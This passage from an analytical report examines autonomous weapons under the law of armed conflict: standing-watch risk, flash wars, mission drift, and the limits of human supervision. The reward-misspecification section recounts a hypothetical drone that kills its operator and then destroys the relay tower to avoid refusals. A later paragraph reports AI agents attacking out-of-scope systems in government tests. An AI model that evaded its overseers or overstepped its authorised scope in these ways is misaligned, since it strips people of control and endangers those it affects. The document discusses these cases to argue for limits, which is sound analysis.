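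The gun's ability to recognise surrender would help only if the soldier surrendered in the expected way. The ICRC notes that the law has no single agreed sign of surrender. States disagree even about the white flag, which means surrender for some, including France and Belgium, but only a wish to talk for others, including Canada and the United States. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may also look much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A human sentry could make the same mistake, particularly at night, but could also wait a few seconds or shout a question.

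### When the human assessment is out of date

Standing-watch weapons are hard to fit into the law of armed conflict because the law expects someone to assess an attack, while the weapon separates that assessment from the strike. The objection runs as follows:

1. The law requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to judge whether it will be lawful.
2. With a weapon on a standing watch, activation is the last decision that any person has to make.
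3. Whether a strike is proportionate depends on which civilians are near the target and on what destroying the target would achieve, both at the time of the strike.
4. These facts can change after activation.
5. The only human assessment may therefore be out of date when the weapon fires.

Suppose a navy mines a channel that only enemy warships use. Seven weeks later the enemy moves its fleet to another port, and ferries start to carry refugees through the channel. The mines have not changed, but the officer's assessment of the channel is now out of date. The ICRC adds that attackers must consider indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee. For example, a ship sunk in the seventh week might block the channel and cut off a city's food supply, even if a wreck would have done little damage in the first week.

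The military advantage can also change. Sinking a supply ship on the second day may prevent a landing, but by the fiftieth day the landing may be over. The law counts only a "concrete and direct" advantage, which the ICRC interprets as excluding speculative gains. It is hard to see how an officer could name a concrete gain from sinking an unknown ship on an unknown date. Some states avoid part of this problem by assessing the advantage of an attack as a whole. They can then count the advantage of closing the channel, which changes less over time than the advantage of sinking any one ship. But this approach does not make the civilian harm more predictable.

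The second step is open to doubt when a crew supervises the weapon. If someone watches the screen and could stop the gun, letting it fire might count as a decision, but only if they have enough time and information to make one. They have very little of either in the last ten seconds of a missile's flight. The second step is plainly true for an unattended mine.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, because the law judges an attacker by what they could reasonably expect beforehand. A careful assessment does not become unlawful if a ferry company then unexpectedly changes its route. The objection does show that the person who activates the weapon has to forecast the facts instead of observing them. A forecast may be as good as an observation over ten minutes, but usually not over three months.

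The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation makes this a legal problem as well as a practical one. On that view, a mine that sinks a ship after ninety days has carried out a ninety-day attack, and the duty to suspend an attack can naturally be read as applying throughout. Nobody can fulfil that duty with a mine that has no off switch. To support its view, the ICRC cites Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which applies several rules that normally govern attacks to the laying of mines. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea, so it supports the ICRC's view only by analogy.

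If the attack began only when the sensors registered a ship, there might be no person who "decides upon" it, and it would be unclear who must take precautions. The ICRC's reading is awkward for long-lasting weapons, but under it someone still has a duty to think about the strike before it happens.

### Deciding in advance

A naval officer might reply that they had already decided that if a missile came at the ship, the gun should shoot it down. People often make conditional decisions like this. A sentry has orders about whom to shoot before anyone approaches the gate, and a pilot has rules of engagement before take-off. A decision made early is still a real decision, and it may even be a better one, since the officer had time to think and was not frightened.

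Saxon is sceptical of relying on such decisions. He expects that as these weapons become faster, people will at best be "programmers of the law", which he considers a poor substitute for reasoning while the weapon operates. His objection seems too strong for missile defence, where people without a rule written in advance would usually have to act on reflex.

A conditional decision is sound if nearly everything that meets the condition is something the commander would choose to attack. Phalanx comes close to meeting this standard in wartime on the open sea. An object flying very fast and low towards a warship is almost certainly a missile, with no crew who might surrender, and the engagement takes place in a small space around the ship. Most of the facts that could make the attack wrong are either part of the condition or unlikely to arise.

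The same firing condition may work well in one place and fail badly ten miles away. If the ship anchors beside a friendly air base, a jet returning from a mission may come in fast, low and towards the ship. American Patriot batteries deployed to stop missiles shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A mine's condition is much weaker, because a magnetic and acoustic signature is poor evidence of who is on board. Limits on place and time have to compensate for this. If the navy announces a danger area, neutral ships can stay out of it, and a timer can make the mines harmless after a set period. States recognised the importance of such limits long before the debate about autonomous weapons. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also requires anchored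 mines to become harmless if they break loose from their moorings. However, timers can fail, and a navy that wants to surprise its enemy has a reason not to announce a minefield.

A sentry gun also differs from a human sentry in that it applies only the exceptions someone programmed into it. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to shoot anyone who crosses a line, and a child runs across it after a ball. The order makes no exception for children, but the officer relied on the soldier's common sense to make one. So a commander has to think of more exceptions when giving a conditional order to a machine than when giving the same order to a person.

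Nobody can list every exception in advance, but limits on time, place and target reduce the need to do so by keeping the unlisted cases away from the weapon. A gun that fires only at missiles does not need to be able to recognise a child, and a mine that stops working after two days is unlikely to harm refugees who set out seven weeks later. Such limits therefore work well for missile defence but only sometimes for mines. They work badly for a sentry gun that treats every human being as a target, because people behave in too many ways for the limits to exclude all the hard cases. According to the ICRC, states have restricted landmines and most have banned the anti-personnel kind, but the treaties that do this largely leave open the problem of a weapon that triggers a strike by itself.

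### The same weapon for six hours and for thirty days

The time limit matters even if nothing in the area changes. Suppose a weapon on watch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly firing at each harmless object that passes, and ten such objects pass every hour. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance of wrongful fire per object and *n* is the number of objects, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

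1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Time on watch | Harmless objects | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60 | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 240 | 2.4% |
| 7 days | 1,680 | 15% |
| 30 days | 7,200 | 51% |

A commander might reasonably accept a risk of 0.6 per cent if the ship is in serious danger for six hours, but it would be a mistake to leave the weapon on for a month on that basis. To bring the thirty-day risk down to 0.6 per cent, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1.2 million. Alternatively, the commander could limit traffic to two objects a day, or switch the weapon on only when there is reason to expect an attack.

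Deploying more weapons raises the chance of a wrongful attack, just as keeping one on watch for longer does. Twenty of these weapons on watch for a single day would together encounter 4,800 harmless objects, and the chance that at least one weapon wrongly fires would be about 38 per cent. A defence ministry that approves a weapon for a whole fleet therefore accepts a larger risk than any one captain can see.

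The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a shared fault that testing had not revealed: when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down. Similarly, a weapon on watch might classify every kind of vessel correctly except one type of dredger. It could work perfectly for weeks until such a dredger arrived, and then fire at each one it met. For the same average error rate, shared faults make a month without wrongful attacks more likely than the formula gives, but they also make several wrongful attacks more likely once something goes wrong.

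Scharre concludes that failures in complex systems are inevitable over a long enough period. For a simple fuse, that period could be centuries, so his conclusion does not show that every standing watch will end in an accident. It is more worrying for large software systems. He cites industry figures of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rates, a million-line program would contain 100 to 500 errors. Most would presumably never cause a weapon to fire, but nobody can test every combination of circumstances to find the errors that might.

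The harm that follows from a first wrongful shot depends on what Scharre calls "damage potential", which includes the weapon's rate of fire, ammunition supply and range, and how long it takes someone to stop it. A gun with a full magazine needs a supervisor more than an ordinary mine with the same error rate, because the gun can keep firing while the mine can explode only once.

The calculation also leaves out the risk that the assessment becomes outdated. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire on the twentieth day and nobody switches the weapon off, every later shot is wrong, including shots at correctly identified enemy warships.

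### How a shot could start or widen a war

A wrongful shot may kill civilians or friendly forces during a war, and in a crisis between states still at peace it could also start one. Commanders are particularly likely to put defences on automatic in a crisis because they fear a surprise attack. Rival ships and aircraft may also be close together then.

A shot can be politically disastrous even if the weapon makes no mistake. Suppose a ship's gun is set to destroy any foreign drone that comes within two kilometres. It correctly identifies a reconnaissance drone and shoots it down on the morning when the ship's government is due to begin talks with the drone's. A person on watch might have called headquarters first. The officer who wrote the rule weeks earlier was thinking about the ship's safety and could not have known about the talks.

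The danger grows if both sides have automatic weapons. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, among the risks of using them. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, quotes an early warning by Jürgen Altmann, who wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons on both sides would create "strong pressures for fast attack". Each side would fear that waiting for a human decision meant losing its weapons before it could use them. A clash might then develop like this:

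1. A navigation error takes an uncrewed patrol boat from one state across a line that its neighbour claims.
2. The neighbour's coastal defence system starts to track the boat with a radar that it uses for aiming missiles.
3. The boat's software treats that radar signal as the beginning of an attack and fires at the source.
4. Other coastal batteries return fire automatically. They hit the boat and a crewed warship behind it.

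All of this could happen in less than a minute. Somebody approved each rule, and each might be defensible by itself, but nobody on either side decided to fight. Scharre calls a conflict that begins this way a "flash war". The term recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes before they largely recovered. Stock exchanges can suspend trading and cancel some transactions, but no comparable authority can halt two navies or undo the sinking of a ship.

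The sequence depends on the third and fourth steps, in which a weapon fires back at the source of a threat. Phalanx shoots only at the incoming missile, not at the ship or aircraft that launched it, so two warships whose only automatic weapons were Phalanx guns would be unlikely to set each other off. A state that worries about flash wars could therefore let its weapons defend automatically against incoming missiles and still require a person to approve any attack on a crewed ship or a coastal radar. Requiring approval would slow those attacks somewhat, but it would interrupt the sequence before many people died.

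Governments can also choose not to respond to an accident with war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake, and the United States did not go to war over it. The ship's Phalanx was on standby at the time. Leaving a defensive weapon off can be deadly too, and intercepting a missile may prevent escalation as well as damage, since a government is under less pressure to retaliate if the missile doesn't hit.

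Velez-Green argues that automatic sentry guns can even make war less likely. Leaders tend to attack when they expect to win, and a gun that can fire at any hour without human approval makes them expect heavier losses from an invasion. The DMZ is 250 kilometres long, and Seoul is only about 56 kilometres south of it. Simultaneous attacks at several points might overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

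This is a reasonable argument about invasions, but lone defectors and lost patrols are much more common at a border, and the gun's speed is no advantage in dealing with them. The SGR-A1 is also a problematic example, because an automatic mode can deter North Korea only if North Korea believes it exists, and the manufacturer has publicly denied that it does. Velez-Green sensibly suggests that defensive robots should be stationary and have a short range so that nobody can use them for conquest. Those limits would also help contain an accident, since a fixed gun with a range of 800 metres can do little damage beyond the border.

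Sauer reaches the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons in general, arguing that their strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the risk depends on the type of weapon. A short-range weapon that can hit only an attacker who comes to it mostly increases the losses an attacker can expect, while a mobile weapon that can strike first, or strike back at a distance, gives the other side a reason to shoot early.

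The likelihood of a flash war is difficult to test. One method is a wargame, in which people play the governments and commanders in an invented crisis. The American research organisation RAND used one for its report on autonomous systems, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which Sauer cites. A wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, such as a seemingly harmless rule for returning fire, but it cannot establish how often real states would take that route. The players go through only a few crises and know that nobody will die, and the organisers have to assume how the machines would behave.

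Researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models, the software behind chatbots, play national leaders. They can repeat these simulations many times, so they aren't limited to a small number of games. But the results may depend on how they word the scenario, which options they offer and which version of a model they use. A more basic problem is that a language model playing a president picks a policy from a description in words, while an automatic weapon on watch, such as Phalanx, compares a radar track with a set of limits. A model's quickness to launch missiles in a game is a reason not to let it advise a president, but it is very little evidence of whether two automatic defence systems would provoke each other.

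A more relevant test would simulate the weapons themselves in thousands of ordinary encounters between ships, aircraft and drones. Researchers would need realistic sensor errors and both sides' firing rules. States keep those rules secret because an enemy who knew them could evade the weapon or trick it into firing. So each side can test its own rules thoroughly but still has to guess how they would interact with the other side's.

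## Weapons that change the aims of their mission

People who use mines, Harpy munitions or automatic guns don't know what these weapons will hit, or when, but they have decided what the weapons are for. Weapons that can change their own purpose are far rarer than weapons that choose targets or start attacks, yet several governments treat the decision about purpose as the most important of the three. France and six other European states would ban weapons that can change their own missions and regulate most of the rest.

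A change of mission could be as minor as flying around a thunderstorm or as serious as starting a second war. These changes are easier to tell apart by using a single order as an example.

### One order and three grades of revision

A commander sends out an armed drone at 14:30 with the order "suppress the radar at site A, inside box B, until 18:00". Box B is a 30-by-20-kilometre rectangle on the map. Suppressing a radar means keeping it from working for a time, so the drone does not have to destroy it, and succeeds if the crew leaves the radar off because a drone is overhead. The commander wants the radar suppressed because friendly aircraft will fly past at 17:00, but the order does not include this reason.

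The drone reaches site A and finds it empty. The radar was on a lorry, and the lorry has left. The software could now revise the mission in three ways, each going further than the last:

1. It finds a new route to the same aim.
2. It adopts a new intermediate goal, such as another type of target or another part of the box.
3. It changes the aim itself, or the limits that the commander set.

| What the drone does | Grade | What remains of the order |
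|---|---|---|
| Circles site A in case the lorry returns | 1 | Everything |
| Finds the same radar one kilometre away, inside the box | 1 | Everything except the exact place |
| Attacks a different radar at site C, inside the box | 2 | The box and the deadline |
| Attacks the vehicle that passes on the radar's data | 2 | The box and the deadline |
| Follows the radar out of the box | 3 | The target and the deadline |
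| Keeps attacking the radar until 20:00 | 3 | The target and the box |
| Starts hunting missile launchers, to weaken the enemy's air defences generally | 3 | At most the box and the deadline |

A higher grade is not always more dangerous. When the drone finds the same radar a kilometre away, it has changed very little, but the commander checked only site A for civilians, and the lorry may now be next to a clinic. A drone that gives up at 15:30 and flies home has abandoned its aim altogether, but nobody on the ground is worse off. The danger therefore also depends on whether a revision allows more force or less. Designers could let a weapon shrink its own box, stop early or drop a target, but never do the opposite. The friendly aircraft would lose some protection if the drone gave up, but the commander has to plan for that anyway, because any drone can break down.

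The grade also depends on how the commander words the order. The purpose of suppressing the radar is to get the aircraft through. If the order had been "make sure our aircraft can pass at 17:00", attacking the data vehicle would be another route to the same aim. A broader order can therefore make what would have been a new intermediate goal, or even a new aim, count as a new route, without any change to the software. A manufacturer could truthfully claim that its weapon never changes its aim if customers set the aim broadly enough.

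A precise order can keep a switch of targets within the original mission. Suppose the commander adds: "If site A is empty, attack any radar of the same type inside the box." If the drone then strikes site C, it has not changed its mission, because a person foresaw the situation and decided what should happen. An observer on the ground could not tell this strike from one that the software came up with by itself without examining the order and the software.

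### What the British, French and Chinese definitions cover

Three governments have defined autonomous weapons by abilities beyond selecting and engaging targets. Each definition describes a different ability, and only the French one is about changing the mission, although commentators often group all three together as very demanding.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual that the ministry has since withdrawn, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired state, and would not depend on human oversight, though people might still provide it. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. An automated system, by contrast, follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules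 can predict its output.

Harpy is automated by this standard, since it compares signals with a library and dives. To be autonomous under the British definition, a drone at the empty site would have to work out that the radar mattered because of the aircraft, and then look for another way to protect them. The definition covers choosing new routes and intermediate goals. But it describes skill in pursuing an aim that somebody else has set, and does not require the drone to change that aim. A weapon that understood its commander's intent would presumably be less likely to depart from it than a cruder weapon.

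French officials have concentrated on the limits of the mission. In 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, issued its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*. The opinion reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation and are therefore likely to depart from the framework people set for them. War on the Rocks, an American website on defence, quotes a fuller definition that singles out rules on "target engagement". The committee's other category, "partially autonomous" weapons, may identify, classify, intercept and engage targets, but only within limits of time and space and under conditions that the command has set.

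France's later submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), includes an annex written with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. The annex proposes to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The seven states say they mean systems capable of setting their own objectives, or of "modifying, without any human validation, their initial programme or their mission framework". This is almost exactly the third grade of revision, so the proposed ban would cover the drone that leaves box B or stays until 20:00 on its own.

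The words "without any human validation" create a loophole. A drone that sends a request to leave box B is legal under this wording, even if an officer approves every such request within a second.

For weapons that France would allow, the committee's guidelines are stricter than the definition suggests. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, so the drone would need approval before attacking the radar at site C. In an emergency, the command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework. The guideline on changing targets also allows only people to cancel the mission. The committee probably did not count breaking off a single strike as cancelling a mission. If it did, the rule would be a bad one, because it would stop a drone from breaking off an attack when a child appeared.

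France's 2024 submission is a little looser, requiring that people remain able to approve any "substantial" modification of the mission's parameters. Negotiators in Geneva have drafted their own clause on such modifications. The French wording is difficult to apply because the drone's software has to classify a change as substantial before it asks anyone to approve it. Flying fifty metres outside the box to turn around is surely not substantial, and flying ten kilometres outside surely is. For the cases in between, the threshold will usually be written into the software by an engineer who has never seen the battlefield.

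The committee rejects weapons that rewrite their own rules mostly on grounds of authority. It argues that they would break the chain of command and conflict with a principle of the French constitution, under which the state must be free to decide how to use its armed forces. This differs from the usual objection to machines killing people. When a weapon picks the wrong lorry, the government still decided to attack lorries. If a weapon replaced "suppress the radar" with "destroy the air defences", it would be pursuing an aim that no minister or general had chosen, even if it hit only lawful targets.

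China set out its criteria in a 2018 position paper and repeated them in 2022. They are five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it: a lethal payload, no human intervention during the whole task, no way of stopping the weapon, indiscriminate killing, and "evolution". The online publication Lawfare quotes the description of evolution, in which a device learns from its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

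Evolution in this sense is a change in what a weapon can do, not in the aims of its mission. A drone that taught itself to recognise a new type of radar would have gained a capability while still following its order, whereas a drone with no ability to learn could leave its assigned area because of one badly written line of code. "Human expectations" is also an odd standard because it depends on how much people knew, so even an ordinary weapon can exceed the expectations of a user who knows little about it.

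### Whether any existing weapon would qualify

The British manual stated that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all". A report by the lower house of the French parliament, the Assemblée nationale, has a heading that makes the same point. Critics see this as the main fault of such definitions, because a government gives up nothing by promising not to build a weapon that nobody can build.

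In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the organisation Article 36 called the British definition "narrow and futuristic" and argued that it undermined Britain's pledge not to develop these weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee in April 2023, added that the definition differed from those of other states, which made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate. As an example of the confusion the definition can cause, he pointed to later British doctrine on air power, which still claimed that the country had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Yet Britain had ordered the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition, and its manufacturer's officials had claimed that the technology for it to fly "a fully autonomous mission" "pretty much exists today".

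The two claims are compatible because the manufacturer meant that the munition could find and strike a target on its own, not that it could understand a commander's intent. The manufacturer also maintains that an operator must approve each strike. But a member of the public who heard only the British pledge would probably think it ruled out more than it did.

The Chinese list is narrower still. A weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to meet it, so, as Lawfare points out, one with limited human involvement or a failsafe for shutting it down would not qualify. Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, and military commanders would probably not want a weapon that nobody could stop. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that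 in April 2018 the Chinese delegation called for a ban only on the use of such weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force announced a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

There is a case for banning a weapon before it exists. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. Agreement was easier because no armed force had to give up a weapon it relied on. Lundgren and Wood otherwise object to demanding definitions, but they think a separate definition of weapons that learn in use would be useful because such weapons are probably illegal and worth banning in advance.

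The objection is therefore strongest when a government has only the narrow definition. France has a second category, and proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale for weapons that select their own targets within a framework. The French policy report *For a Meaningful AI*, on the website AI for Humanity, had warned against a definition so wide that it endangers existing weapons or so narrow that it covers none of the relevant ones. Using two categories is a reasonable way to avoid both problems. The remaining risk is political, since a government could heavily publicize the ban and let the regulation of everything else fail.

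Fielded weapons can change their missions only in fairly modest ways. Cruise missiles and drones can change their route. When Harpy switches from a silent radar to another one, it is still within its order, because its crew sent it to attack radars in an area. All British armed remotely piloted aircraft have a procedure for losing contact with the pilot. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they may circle or climb to restore the link, return to base, or fly to a safe area. An aircraft that does this abandons its mission, but it follows a plan that people wrote and doesn't attack anything on the way.

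Nobody has publicly shown that a fielded weapon enlarges its own area, extends its own deadline or replaces its own task. Few if any of the weapons in Roff's 2016 database, which Conn describes, could set their own goals. *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*, an article on the French military website Theatrum Belli, judges that a weapon able to assign itself objectives seems far from feasible today but is attainable, at first within narrow fields of operation. That is probably right, because a drone needs only a ranking of targets to switch from one radar to another but would need some model of the war to invent a new campaign.

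### How a mission could drift

A weapon's mission can change without the machine wanting anything. Such changes are more ordinary than the one science fiction has led people to expect, in which a weapon turns against its makers.

One case begins with a vague order, of the kind Roff expected armed forces to give more often. If the order is "protect the aircraft", the software has to turn it into a list of targets. The list may start with radars, then add missile launchers, the vehicles that supply them, and the fuel depot that supplies the vehicles. Each step follows from the one before, but the commander might have stopped at the missile launchers and never wrote that limit into the order.

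#### An objective that leaves something out

A more precise objective can also cause trouble. Planning software needs a score to compare possible actions, and the score includes only what someone put into it. As with a sentry gun, nobody can rely on common sense to supply what was left out.

Suppose the drone's software gets 100 points if the radar is of no use to the enemy until 18:00. It estimates a 40 per cent chance of finding the lorry, so the search has an expected score of 0.4 × 100 = 40. A communications mast inside the box carries the radar's data and also the district's emergency calls. Destroying the mast would have a 90 per cent chance of cutting the radar off, for an expected score of 90, so the software picks the mast.

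The drone has stayed inside the box and within its deadline, so limits of space and time do not prevent this. The designers might respond by subtracting a penalty *c* for destroying a mast. The software would then prefer to search for the lorry only if

90 − *c* < 40, or *c* > 50.

If they set the penalty at 30, the drone still destroys the mast. Even a penalty of 60 fails if the chance of finding the lorry drops from 40 to 20 per cent, because the mast then scores 30 and the search only 20. A penalty only lowers the mast's score, so the mast can still be the best option if the mission is difficult enough. If the software instead has a fixed target list that contains only radars, it cannot choose the mast at any score.

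AI researchers have seen this kind of failure in practice. In 2016 OpenAI trained software to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The software found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

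A much more famous example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. An operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When it lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. News reports described this as a simulation the air force had run. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the air force had never run.

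Readers can check the scenario's reasoning, even though it is not evidence of how any drone behaves. If there are ten missile sites worth ten points each and the operator refuses four of them, a drone that obeys gets 60 points and a drone that kills the operator gets 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that score to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still yields 100. The designers therefore have to anticipate attacks on the tower, the antenna and any other way for the drone to avoid a refusal.

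The argument holds only if the software can treat an operator or a tower as a target, predict that losing the operator will raise its score, and keep attacking after contact ends. Harpy meets only the last condition. A drone that can attack only radars that match its library, and that flies home when it loses its link, could not do what the colonel described. The thought experiment is a good warning against giving a weapon a score to raise, a free choice of means and permission to continue without contact.

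General AI agents, software that carries out long tasks on computers, have gone beyond their instructions in tests. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope systems in simulations without being asked to, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

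These findings show that even a very capable system can overstep its limits while working on a task that people gave it. Neither finding involved a weapon, so they do not show that any weapon behaves this way. A seeker that matches radar signals does not make plans, so it cannot overstep its limits in this way. The findings would be directly relevant if an armed force let a general agent plan strikes or assign targets to drones.

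#### Learning during use

Engineers train and test most recognition software, then freeze it before use, so the version in the field is the one they tested. Software that learns during use continues to adjust itself on the mission.

In a hypothetical case, a fleet of reusable drones shares what each one learns. In the first week the drones find six radars under camouflage nets, so the software gives more weight to nets. In the second week they find a net with a vague warm shape underneath, which is enough for a match, but the shape is a market stall with a generator. Nobody has changed the order to attack radars, but in practice the fleet now attacks things under nets.

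Weapons that keep learning after deployment are hard to test. If a weapon passes *n* independent trials without failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Three thousand faultless trials thus suggest a failure rate under 1 in 1,000, in conditions like those of the trials. But that figure applies only to the software that was tested, and after two weeks of learning, the fleet is running different software that nobody has tested.

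Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon could not pass its legal review. This seems right for learning that affects what the weapon attacks, but it is too broad a claim about learning in general. A drone that adjusts to a worn propeller or a crosswind also changes some of its internal settings, but engineers can cap the adjustment and test the drone at both ends of the range. The French committee was more cautious, asking only that armed forces clearly specify the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission.

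Combat also provides poor data for weapons that learn. A munition that explodes on impact can't record the result. A drone that survives may detect a fire and record a success, even though it has burned a market stall. Unless people check these results before using them to update the fleet's software, the updates will increase the software's confidence in wrong decisions.

#### Swarms that share out the work

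In a swarm, several drones coordinate, and the swarm's mission can change even when no single drone has changed its own. Drones often divide the work by a kind of auction. A drone that finds a target signals the others, each of them sends back a bid based on the distance it would have to fly and the battery it would use, and the lowest bidder goes.

Suppose the commander sends twelve drones instead of one, and eight of them circle site A while four search the box. A searching drone finds a radar at site C and announces it, and two drones leave site A to attack it. Another searcher finds a third radar, and three more leave. By 16:30 the last drones have left site A too, because the auction assigns value to targets but none to watching an empty field. At 16:50 the lorry returns to site A and the crew switches on the radar, ten minutes before the aircraft arrive. Each bid was sensible under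 the auction's rules, but together the bids replaced the commander's task with a different one.

Limits can also be lost when one drone passes a target to another. If the message gives the target's type and position but not the edges of box B, a drone from another mission with a larger box may take on the attack. The French committee foresaw a similar problem, and one of its guidelines bars a weapon from giving another weapon a mission that departs from the original framework without prior approval from the chain of command.

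Engineers can deal with part of this quite simply. If each message carries the limits of the original order and each drone checks them before it attacks, the swarm stays within those limits. Keeping the swarm at its task also takes a rule such as "always leave two drones over site A", which someone can write only if they foresee the problem. Lundgren and Wood describe swarming as not yet fully mature, though developers claim steady progress, so there is little public experience to learn from.

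### Whether machines should have a subordinate's initiative

Armies generally want soldiers to adapt when circumstances change, rather than follow orders to the letter. Mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues would extend to machines, depends on this. A platoon that finds site A empty should not wait there until 18:00. Its lieutenant, who knows about the aircraft, will look for the radar elsewhere and may well attack the data vehicle instead. If we praise the lieutenant for this, it seems inconsistent to forbid a machine to do the same.

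The case for letting a drone change its own mission is strongest when jamming prevents it from contacting its operator. An army whose drones could adapt would then have an advantage over one whose drones returned to base.

Lieutenants have less freedom than the analogy suggests. Australian doctrine, on which Hepworth and colleagues draw, calls for disciplined initiative within the commander's intent. That allows new routes and many new intermediate goals, but not a new aim. Armies are also careful about boundaries. The box on the map may be there because another unit is operating outside it or because friendly artillery is about to fire there. A sensible lieutenant who wants to cross the line calls the neighbouring unit first, if possible. The analogy therefore gives little support for letting a drone leave the box on its own.

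Officers also get this wrong. In August 1870 the Prussian general Karl von Steinmetz moved his army across a neighbouring army's path, against the chief of staff's plans, and some of his troops started a battle at Spicheren that headquarters had not intended. The Prussians won, but Steinmetz lost his command the following month. Armies accept such risks because they have reasons to trust most subordinates and ways to deal with those they cannot trust.

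Those reasons don't carry over easily. In the earlier assessment that Hepworth and colleagues revised, Bunker (2020) answered "no" for mutual trust, "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, and "yes" only for risk acceptance and competence. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine is more likely to misread its orders and act beyond acceptable bounds in a complex environment.

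Software may deserve less than a plain "yes" on accepting risk. It can compare a 40 per cent chance with a 90 per cent one, as in the case of the mast. But a lieutenant who accepts a risk is often risking their own life and career, and in every case may later have to explain the decision. The software has nothing at stake. It can calculate risks to other people very quickly, which is useful to a commander but is not the same virtue as being willing to accept a risk oneself.

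A lieutenant also interprets the order using a lifetime of unwritten knowledge, and the army can punish an officer who goes too far. A lieutenant who misreads the commander's intent puts one platoon in the wrong place, but two hundred drones running the same software may all make the same error in interpreting an order.

A defender of the analogy could answer that future machines may understand intent well, perhaps better than tired young officers do. That is possible, but the British definition required this same ability, and the British ministry thought a system that had it might never exist. Anyone who dismisses that definition as science fiction cannot also rely on the ability it describes to justify giving weapons more freedom. Armed forces would need evidence that a machine interprets orders correctly in unfamiliar situations, including those where the right interpretation is to stop.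 Such a machine might satisfy the "tracking" condition for human control by responding to its commander's reasons, but it would still need fixed limits for the times when it got those reasons wrong.

Commanders can get some of the benefit without relying on the machine's initiative. Hepworth and colleagues credit an earlier version of meaningful human command to Devitt, who borrowed an idea from medicine. Patients sometimes write down in advance which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander could likewise write down what a weapon may do in different situations if contact is lost.

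For the drone at site A, such a directive might permit a search of the rest of the box until 17:30, allow an attack only on a radar of the same type at least 500 metres from any building on the map, and otherwise send the drone home. This covers the most likely surprises and lets the commander make the decisions calmly before launch. It won't cover everything. For example, the lorry may have parked in a refugee camp that is too new to be on the map, where the 500-metre rule would give little protection. The directive would have to exclude tents as well, and the drone would have to recognise them. If the drone goes home when it meets a situation the directive doesn't cover, it leaves the aircraft unprotected, and the commander needs another plan for them. If it improvises instead, it may protect them, or it may attack something that no one would have agreed to.

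## Whether a human supervisor can restore control

The usual remedy for a weapon that might pick the wrong target, fire at the wrong moment or drift from its mission is to have a person supervise it. The weapon either waits for the supervisor to approve each attack (L3 on the scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted) or attacks unless the supervisor stops it (L4). The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor is asleep, overloaded or cut off and does nothing, because a weapon that needs approval then makes no attacks, while one that is subject only to a veto can carry out all of them.

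### What a veto needs

To stop a wrongful attack, a supervisor needs:

- notice that the weapon is about to attack;
- enough understanding of the target, and of how the weapon works, to see that the attack would be wrong;
- time to decide and act before the weapon strikes;
- a working link to the weapon;
- willingness to overrule it.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) gives a similar list, based on a study of air defence. Besides having the power to abort, operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output.

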